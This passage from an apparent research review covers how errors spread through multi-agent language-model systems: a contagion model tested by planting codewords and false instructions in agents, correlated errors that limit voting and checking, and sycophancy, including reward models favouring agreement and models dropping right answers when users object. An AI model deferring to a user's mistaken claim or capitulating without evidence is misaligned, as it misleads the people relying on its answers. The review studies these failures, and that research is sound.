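The team also tested where a centralized system should use its strongest model. On 100 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, weak orchestrators with strong workers did better than strong orchestrators with weak workers in all three model families (21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic and 23% against 18% for Google). These gaps are small for 100 questions, but they are a reason for caution about AI-Q's design, which pairs a strong orchestrator with a small model for research. The orchestrator may cause most of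 the citation errors, while weak researchers may do more to limit the number of correct answers.

### When does a false claim spread through a team?

Success rates do not show how one false claim moves between agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model similar to those for infectious disease. It has four main quantities:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. The average over all agents is S(t).
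- A is a grid that records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 otherwise.
- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that relies on it.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for instance after checking it.

The probability for the next round is:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

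The first part covers agents that already relied on the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. The product (∏) is the probability that an agent doesn't pick up the claim from any of the agents it reads. With β = 0.4, an agent adopts it 40% of the time after reading one agent that relies on the claim, and 64% of the time after reading two. The model treats the two as separate influences even if both copied the claim from the same page.

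While few agents rely on the claim, the formula simplifies, and the claim spreads if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, and it measures how strongly the connections feed the agents' outputs back to them. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four workers. If agents drop a claim 30% of the time (δ = 0.3), it spreads in the first team when β exceeds 7.5% and in the second when β exceeds 15%.

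To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four team structures and chose the values of β and δ that best matched the results. The fitted values of S(t) typically differed from the observed values by 3 to 7 percentage points.

This is a weak test, because the team fitted two parameters to four comparisons per structure and did not check the fit on new data. The fitted values of δ were close to zero, but the planted text was a codeword rather than a factual claim, so agents had no reason to correct it. The typical gap was about 17 points on logs from six agent frameworks in which the planted text was a false instruction within a real task.

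The growth condition also fails for a one-way chain, the design closest to the arithmetic at the start. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents, with a fitted β of 0.92. The condition fails here because it describes errors that circulate in a loop, and an error can travel the length of a chain in a single pass. At β = 0.92, an error would cross all four links between five agents 72% of the time, even if each agent had only one chance to pick it up.

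The condition can also hold when an error hardly spreads. In one framework, LangGraph, checking the messages between agents reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 18%, but βρ(A) was still larger than δ. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

In a more direct test of how errors spread, they put an outdated notice about a move to a new data source in the first agent's instructions in each of the six frameworks. Every agent came to rely on the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though the teams included a reviewer or tester. Agents are meant to follow their instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a note would probably spread less.

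The team also reports that late corrections must overcome more accumulated error. A correction at step 2 followed an average of 1.0 affected rounds, and one at step 6 followed 3.9. But this measure counts errors made before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

In teams with a central agent, the infection rate depended heavily on where the false claim started. The rate was 100% in both CrewAI and LangGraph when the claim started with the central agent, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker. A worker's error has to get past the central agent to reach the other workers, whereas a false assumption in the central agent's plan can enter every worker's task at once.

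## Can several models outvote or catch one another's errors?

Agents that read one another's work can pass a mistake along. Models that answer the same question separately may cancel out one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. The same is true when one model checks another's answer.

### How much can a vote gain?

If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and err independently, the majority is right on 89.6% of questions. All three are right on 51.2% (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

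Suppose that on half of the questions, the three models are either all right or all wrong. Voting can't help on those questions, so accuracy there stays at 80%. On the other half it is still 89.6%, which makes 84.8% overall. If all errors were independent, a large enough pool of models would be right almost every time, but with half the outcomes shared, accuracy levels off at 90% however many models are added.

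*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding models can reduce a vote's error rate only so far when one hidden factor influences all their answers. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.5, the paper's formula implies that the vote will still be wrong on about 12% of questions, however many models take part.

Researchers often summarise this loss as a number of effective votes. The correlation between two models' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. It is 0.5 in the example with half the outcomes shared. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates would have the same variance, so n correlated models count as that many votes. With ρ = 0.5, three models count as 1.5 votes, and adding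 more models never raises the total above two.

The formula describes averages, but most systems take votes. It also assumes that every model's errors have the same variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that if the variances differ, the formula holds only for errors rescaled to a common variance.

A deeper limitation is that a correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any pool of three or more models. In each of the pools below, every model is right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5:

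| Pool of three models | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on half the questions | 65.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 84.8% |
| Never exactly two wrong | 64% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Never exactly one wrong | 72% | 0% | 24% | 4% | 72% |

The formula gives 1.5 effective votes for all three pools, yet in the last one a vote does worse than any single model.

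With panels of model judges, the number of effective votes also shows how redundant the panel is but doesn't predict whether it will beat its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was not meaningfully better than its best judge on any dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data had only 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge.

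### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

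For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the team looked only at the questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the team knew of no public link between them.

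On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce less variety than expected.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong option, which people also choose. Faulty answer keys could add to the agreement among the best models, since the leaderboard would mark them all wrong for giving the same correct answer.

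*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. At that average, three models count as about 1.2 independent votes. The result was nearly the same after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

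These correlations overstate how many misconceptions the models share, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this bias, because it runs in the same direction in all three.

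*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made when marking psychology assignments from three British universities. The raw correlations between the models' errors were 0.90 to 0.93. They were still 0.74 to 0.78 after the team adjusted for the human mark, which is used to calculate every error. On the 608 assignments in the main test, all three models missed the human mark in the same direction 63.4% of the time, compared with an expected 18.8% if their errors were independent.

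Some of that agreement may reflect mistakes by the human markers, since each assignment had only one human mark and markers often disagree. But the models also all marked assignments with a human mark below 50 about 12 points too high, and those in the top class about 12 points too low. They agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their marks were furthest from the human ones, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

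*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among fifteen models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions without search. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

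The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, though some scored below 60%. If their errors had been independent, a majority would still have been right on about 98% of the questions. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by roughly 14 points, so the weak models alone don't explain the result.

Search might have removed some of these errors or made them differ between models. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models' training. A search system could look for both, but it would add the risk that every model reads the same wrong page.

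### When does pooling beat the best model?

The Colombian vote scored lower than the best model, but higher than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 points above their average. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on whether the alternative is the best model or one chosen without knowing which is best.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) compared majority votes among groups of three models with each group's best member, using 30 models and difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the 4,060 possible groups. That comparison favours the single model, because Kim identified the best member using the same questions. When Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of groups. Both figures cover only the 356 questions for which every model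 gave a readable answer. The 144 excluded questions were harder and divided the models more, so the figures might differ on all 500.

In every group, other models correctly answered some questions that the best model missed. The difficulty is knowing which answer to choose. Chen calculated the most that any method of choosing could gain. If every model in a group is wrong on a share β of the questions, a vote or a router can't be right on more than 1 − β, since it can only return an answer that one of the models gave. The table shows how much improvement this limit allows.

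| Questions | Models | Best model right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Mathematics (Chen) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming (Chen) | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice (Chen) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

The 100% for science is probably partly due to the multiple-choice format, because with 52 models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, and there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Most questions people ask a search assistant don't come with options either. The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that looks up new evidence, though, since it can return an answer that no model gave on its own.

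In practice, routers achieved little of this possible improvement. On an easier mixture of questions, one trained router reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Two stronger routers did worse than the best model. When Chen used GPT-5 mini as the router, it sent every question to the model with the best overall record. The wording of a question apparently gave little indication of which model would answer it correctly.

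Three-model votes also lost to their best member, by an average of 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on the easier mixture. The result changed when Chen used models of similar quality. He took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared pools of different models with pools of repeated answers from the best one. The mixed pools scored 2.7 points higher on average, with gains ranging from 1 to 5 points across 60 ways of dividing the questions. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. In mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

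### Mixing models or repeating one?

In a mixture of agents, several models called proposers each write an answer, and another model, the aggregator, writes a new answer from theirs instead of just counting votes. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the method, found that using different proposers gave better results than repeated answers from one, and that having the aggregator write a new answer worked better than having it pick one of theirs.

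*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputed the benefit of mixing different models. It tested the same six proposers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers with reference answers. The strongest proposer won 53.1% of comparisons alone, and the mixture of all six won 59.1%. But six answers from the strongest proposer, combined by the same aggregator, won 65.7%.

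Li and colleagues suspect that the original study used a weaker model for its repeated answers, though that paper doesn't name it. Their own explanation is that quality trades off against diversity, because adding a different model usually means adding a worse one. In more than 200 further experiments, quality and diversity both improved results, but the best results generally came from strong proposers with fairly little diversity.

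AlpacaEval measures which answer a model judge prefers, so it is a poor measure of factual errors. The team also used tests with correct answers in general knowledge, code and mathematics, with a specialist model for each. On every test, repeating that test's specialist beat all 13 mixtures. In mathematics, though, the specialist was right on 69.6% of the problems alone and only 69.8% when it also combined its own repeated answers. When the team merged the three tests into one, two mixtures beat repetition, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

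Pooling different models is more useful than running one specialist repeatedly when nobody knows in advance which model suits the question. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the model that marked best differed between universities, but a weighted average of the three models came close to the best model at every university. The scores below measure agreement with the human marks, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

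| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Nottingham | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Averaging the models' marks was never reliably better than using the best model, so Corsi and colleagues describe the value of averaging as insurance. GPT-5.4 did well at Cambridge but was the worst marker at the other two universities, so its Cambridge results would have been a poor guide to which model to use at the others.

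If three of five models belong to the same family, they can decide every vote by themselves. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, instead takes a vote within each family and then gives each family a single vote. Its analysis predicts that this helps when families differ in size and models within a family make similar errors, but not when the families are the same size.

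A system can also require more or less than a simple majority. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks where a committee had to approve or reject a case. They allowed for models sharing errors more on bad cases than on good ones, or the reverse, and chose the approval threshold according to how serious each type of error was. This reduced the total loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. A threshold that accounted for seriousness but treated errors as independent reduced it by about 13%, so most of the gain came from accounting for seriousness.

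### Does debate help?

In a debate, models receive one another's answers and arguments and can revise their own answers. One model with a good argument could therefore correct a mistaken majority, which can't happen in a vote. But the debate could also lead the model with the right answer to switch to a wrong one.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested debates among small models that had to judge whether an answer was correct. No debate did better than its strongest member working alone. Voting barely helped either. The best three-judge jury was right on 89.61% of the answers, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4, which used a third of the computation. The leading judges shared most of their mistakes, so a majority vote could correct few of them.

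Kim, Gu and colleagues found that debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on *BrowseComp-Plus*. A plausible reason for the difference is that search agents can bring different documents to a debate, while judges of the same answer can exchange only opinions. Neither study separates the effect of new evidence from that of argument.

### What can a checker catch?

A checker decides whether to accept an answer that another model, or the same one, has written. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, and f the share of right answers that it rejects by mistake. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then:

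e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. Each checker rejects 5% of the right answers.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% | – |
| Catches 20% of errors | 8 | 85.5 | 8.6% | 69% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 4 | 85.5 | 4.5% | 43% |
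| Two independent checkers, each catching 60% | 1.6 | 81.2 | 1.9% | 51% |

A checker that shares the writer's blind spots might catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%, and most of the answers it rejects would then be right. If the system rewrites rejected answers, most of the rewrites therefore risk spoiling a right answer. If it withholds them instead, the user loses some correct answers. Adding a second checker with exactly the same blind spots as the first would leave the share of accepted answers that are wrong at 4.5%.

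Checking lowers the share of errors among accepted answers only if the checker rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Checking becomes less worthwhile as the model writing the answers improves, because the checker rejects more right answers for each error it catches. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a checker that catches 60% of errors and rejects about 5% of right answers will reject about four right answers for every wrong one.

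Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weaker model that checks a stronger one from memory may therefore reject many correct answers.

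### Is a different model a better checker?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. The models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from having a model from another family check it.

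However, whether two models belong to the same family is only a rough guide to how similar their solutions are. In one part of the study, 12 small models from four families checked one another. Checkers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were similar to those of the model they were checking. Between models from different families, too, checking helped less as the models became more similar.

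The gap in error correlation between same-family and different-family pairs of models also varies across studies. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.34 for pairs from different families. Chen's corresponding figures are much closer, at 0.53 and 0.46 on the easier mixture and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. As models from different companies become more accurate and make more similar mistakes, a checker from another family may lose some of its advantage.

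Supplying new evidence can help more than adding another model. The models that Pagadala and colleagues tested seldom corrected an earlier, confident mistake without new evidence. Asking a model to reconsider its answer is therefore a weak way to correct a mistake that comes from a false belief. It is more likely to correct a mistake that the model makes only on some runs.

Some products now combine a second model with search. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes Critique, a feature of the deep research system Researcher that has Claude review a report drafted by GPT before the user receives it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, with a standard error of 1.9.

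The difference is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how much the reviewer helps. Perplexity's system differs from Researcher in its models, its search and much else, and Microsoft tested its own product but took Perplexity's score from an earlier paper. A fair test would run Researcher with Critique, without it, and with GPT reviewing its own draft. It would also count the true claims that the reviewer removed, since a single quality score can hide those losses.

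Researcher also has a mode called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude agents research the same question separately. Microsoft says users receive both full reports and a comparison. Because there is no vote, a correct finding that only one agent made stays visible, but the user has to work out which report is right. If both reports contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

### What if every model reads the same false page?

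Models that would otherwise make different mistakes can make the same one when they rely on the same outdated page. Suppose three models from different companies search for the parking deadline, and all find the city's old page. All three answer 30 days, so the vote is unanimous. A checker that compares the answer with its source will also approve it, because the page does give 30 days.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a similar problem in training. They distinguish errors caused by randomness in the training process from errors caused by the data. Retraining can help with the first kind. But if the data contain no examples of a rare group, every model trained on them may fail on that group, and only more data can fix this.

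Cohen and colleagues' mathematics concerns training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved pages. Running a model again may correct a misreading of a page but can't update an outdated page. They also consider training each model on a separate sample. If one model fails on a given case with probability q, then t models with independent samples all fail with probability qᵗ. At q = 20%, three models would all fail 0.8% of the time. A search system could similarly give each agent different sources, although each would then have less evidence.

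A bad source limits how much a better checking model can help. Suppose that 5 of the 10 wrong answers misread a good page and the other 5 accurately repeat a false one. A checker that catches 60% of the misreadings but accepts whatever the page supports catches 3 errors, and 7.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a checker that catches every misreading, 5.5% are still wrong.

A checker with its own search can do better if it finds different pages. The checking agent that Zhu and colleagues added to DeerFlow used the same model and search results as the writer, so their experiment can't show which limited the checker more. Separating the two effects would require four versions of the checker, with either the writer's model or a different one, and either the writer's search results or new ones.

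Fresh search results do not guarantee a correct answer either, because several websites may have copied the same false figure. For the parking fine, the checker should find out whether the city has changed its rule since the cited page appeared. Counting the pages that give 30 days would not show this, even if a model from a different company did the counting.

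## How does sycophancy arise, and how does a user's belief bend the search?

The wrong figure can also come from the user. Suppose the driver writes, "I think I have 30 days to appeal. Can you check?" A sycophantic model moves its answer towards 30 without good evidence. If the model can search, her belief may also affect which pages it finds, so that the evidence seems to support 30.

### Do developers train models to agree?

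The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trace this account partly to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that both people and reward models gave higher ratings to responses that affirmed the user.

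Newer reward models still favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models only on questions for which that model had given the right answer its highest score. The test added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and the models then favoured the user's answer on 23.7% to 63.3% of those questions.

The highest figure comes from an older model, DeBERTa, and is hard to interpret. DeBERTa favoured the right answer only 60.2% of the time even when the user suggested it, so any suggestion seems to have disrupted its scores. A model from the Allen Institute is a clearer case. It favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58.3% of the time when the user was wrong.

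Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that tracked agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. The results show that training can reward a model for agreeing with a mistake. The team did not train any language models with these rewards, so it is unclear how much of this effect reaches a finished assistant.

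### Or do models treat the user's claim as evidence?

Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much emphasis on approval as a cause of sycophancy. Language models revise their answers in response to all kinds of text in the prompt, which the team calls in-context updating. On this view, the model treats the user's claim as one more piece of information and gives it too much weight.

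The team gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. It then added a sentence to each question backing a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. Claims from an expert or a reference work changed the models' answers far more often than claims from the user, and claims from the user changed them more often than claims from a neutral third party. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

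In another test, the team told each model that either the user or only an independent grader would see its answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that a model agrees only when the user's approval is at stake. The result is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because a habit that training rewarded could persist whoever reads the answer. The two accounts are compatible, and preference training may be one reason why a user's claim influences a model more than a stranger's does.

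Under the updating account, a model that resists a mistaken user may also resist a correct page found through search. Shapira and colleagues found that models which followed users less also followed credible sources less. In a test where half of the claims were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time and a credible source's position 98% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Instructions against sycophancy also lowered both rates.

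The team found the same link inside two small open-weight models. It identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreeing with mistaken users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also responded less to credible sources, even when those sources were right. A crude fix for sycophancy could therefore lower the repair rate of search. These experiments used short claims and lookup results instead of full pages, so the size of that loss in a real search system is unknown.

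### Which behaviours appear at which stage of training?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they measured two different behaviours. One is deference, where the model moves towards a claim that was in the prompt before it answered. The other is capitulation, where the model gives up an answer it has already given because the user objects.

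The team tested 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five open-weight lineages with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints included pretrained models, versions after instruction tuning and preference training, and the released models. All the questions were multiple choice, so the team could read the probability that a model gave to each option.

Let â be the model's own answer and x the answer in the added claim. With p₀ for the probabilities without the claim and p for those with it, the two measures are:

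lead = ln p₀(â) − ln p₀(x)

push = lead − [ln p(â) − ln p(x)]

The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the claimed one 5% has a lead of about 2.8. If the probabilities are 60% and 30%, the lead is about 0.7. A push of 2 would change the answer only in the second case. Most studies count changed answers, and therefore confuse the strength of a claim's effect with the size of the model's lead.

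Every pretrained model showed deference. A professor's claim influenced the models more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong, and a user who insisted influenced them more than the professor. Later training changed the size of these differences but rarely their direction. Across five model lineages, four datasets and ten comparisons between kinds of claim, the pretrained and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the influence came from repetition alone, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

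Later training also made the leads two to twenty times as large. Released models therefore switched answers less often than pretrained ones after a single claim, even though the claims pushed them no less. A larger lead also makes a wrong answer harder to correct.

The models' tendency to give in to users came mostly from training after pretraining. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," three of the four pretrained models usually kept their right answers. The team excluded the fourth because it stopped answering with a letter. Released models dropped more than half of the right answers that had the smallest leads, and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest.

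Preference training can't be the only cause, because capitulation was already present after instruction tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was highest at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

The difference between training stages is less clear when the user names an alternative. If the user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, models with later training switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Putting the same sentence before the question changed 12% to 52% of those answers. But the pretrained Llama 3.1 also switched about half the time. The released version of Qwen2.5 resisted better than its pretrained version when its original answer had a large lead, so training doesn't inevitably make models give in that often.

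Yao and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering, and most of their models were small. Still, commercial assistants use models that have had later training, so a hybrid system probably inherits both behaviours. Deference can affect the answer when the driver mentions 30 days in her first message or a retrieved page gives that figure. Capitulation becomes a risk if she objects after the system has correctly answered 21. This may partly explain why an insistent user led Nemotron back to so many wrong answers in the tests by Pagadala and colleagues.

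### Is "sycophancy" one thing?

Some researchers object to the term "sycophancy". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it in the literature. Researchers give the user a persona, ask "Are you sure?", put misleading keywords in a query, pair an image with a false description, or have another model grade the answers. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure this.

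Evidence from inside the models supports part of the objection. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that agreement with factual mistakes shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or endorsing a user's moral views. A model that does well on a test of one of these behaviors may therefore do badly on a test of another.

Even tests on factual questions can count sycophancy differently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions taken from search queries, without giving them a search tool. When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain". A test that counts only agreement with the user would miss the answers that changed to "uncertain".

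Overall accuracy fell by at most 5.2 points for any model and setting. DeepSeek probably also changed many wrong or uncertain answers to right ones, so some of the changes in answers may be due to instability rather than sycophancy.

### How can a belief affect which pages the system finds?

In a hybrid system, a user's belief can affect the query, which result the model opens, how it reads the page and how it words the answer. With fixed RAG, the belief can affect the search without any decision by the model, because the system may use the user's message as the query. A message that mentions 30 days may match the city's outdated page better than its current one. The same can happen when a question assumes a false belief without stating it.

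*FVA-RAG* (2025) calls this premise-confirming retrieval bias. It proposes treating the first answer as a draft and then searching for evidence against it. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) instead trains a model to score passages by whether they support a correct answer, even when the query contains a user's bias. A project described in Monash University's *Retrieving evidence not reassurance* plans to give a model that answers health questions a balance of supporting and refuting passages. The project page cites *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?*, a manuscript by Wan, Venditti and colleagues about the same bias in RAG systems that check scientific claims.

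Search agents write their own queries, so they could avoid the problem. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether they do. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that agents could not answer from memory and every document had a known role. An agent could run keyword searches, which returned up to three results with short snippets, or open one document at a time.

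One question was who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, written as first-hand records from the time, named the right author, and three later ones named someone else. In some runs, the user added that they believed the wrong author had written the tables but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls.

The table shows the change in each agent's results, in percentage points, between runs with no suggestion and runs in which the user made a wrong suggestion. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the right author. The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence after receiving the wrong suggestion.

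| Model | Accuracy | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence | Wrong suggestion adopted after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
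| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

The small gains for the last three models could be due to chance. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in its searches. When the user suggested the wrong author, 68% of its queries contained that author's name, compared with 15% without a suggestion. The share of runs in which its searches returned counter-evidence fell from 75.5% to 34.5%. It never adopted the user's answer in the 66 cases where it opened counter-evidence, so it seems to have read the documents well but missed the ones it needed.

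Qwen3-Next's searches still returned counter-evidence in 66% of runs, but when it appeared, the model opened it only 39% of the time, down from 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened counter-evidence about as often as before but adopted the wrong name more often afterwards, so a better search engine would do little for it. Sol, in contrast, would benefit little from a better reader.

Searching for the suggested name is a natural way to check a claim, but stopping there is a mistake. This mistake probably did more harm in the test than it would on the web, because the search tool matched keywords and the documents were about 17 words long and generally named only one candidate. A web page that corrects an error often mentions the error too, so a query containing the wrong name might still find the correction.

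When the user suggested the right author, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions lowered it by more, so suggestions would raise Luna's accuracy overall only if users were right more than about 59% of the time.

The results don't establish that sycophancy is the cause. Xiao and Yu note that trust in the user or a bias towards confirming any hypothesis would also fit the results. In other runs, they asked the agents to state their own hypothesis, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. But those hypotheses were rarely comparable with the planted one, since the agents knew nothing about the fictional authors.

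### Does the first result matter most?

Xiao and Yu also tested the order of search results. The first page always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They varied only whether the right or the wrong document came first.

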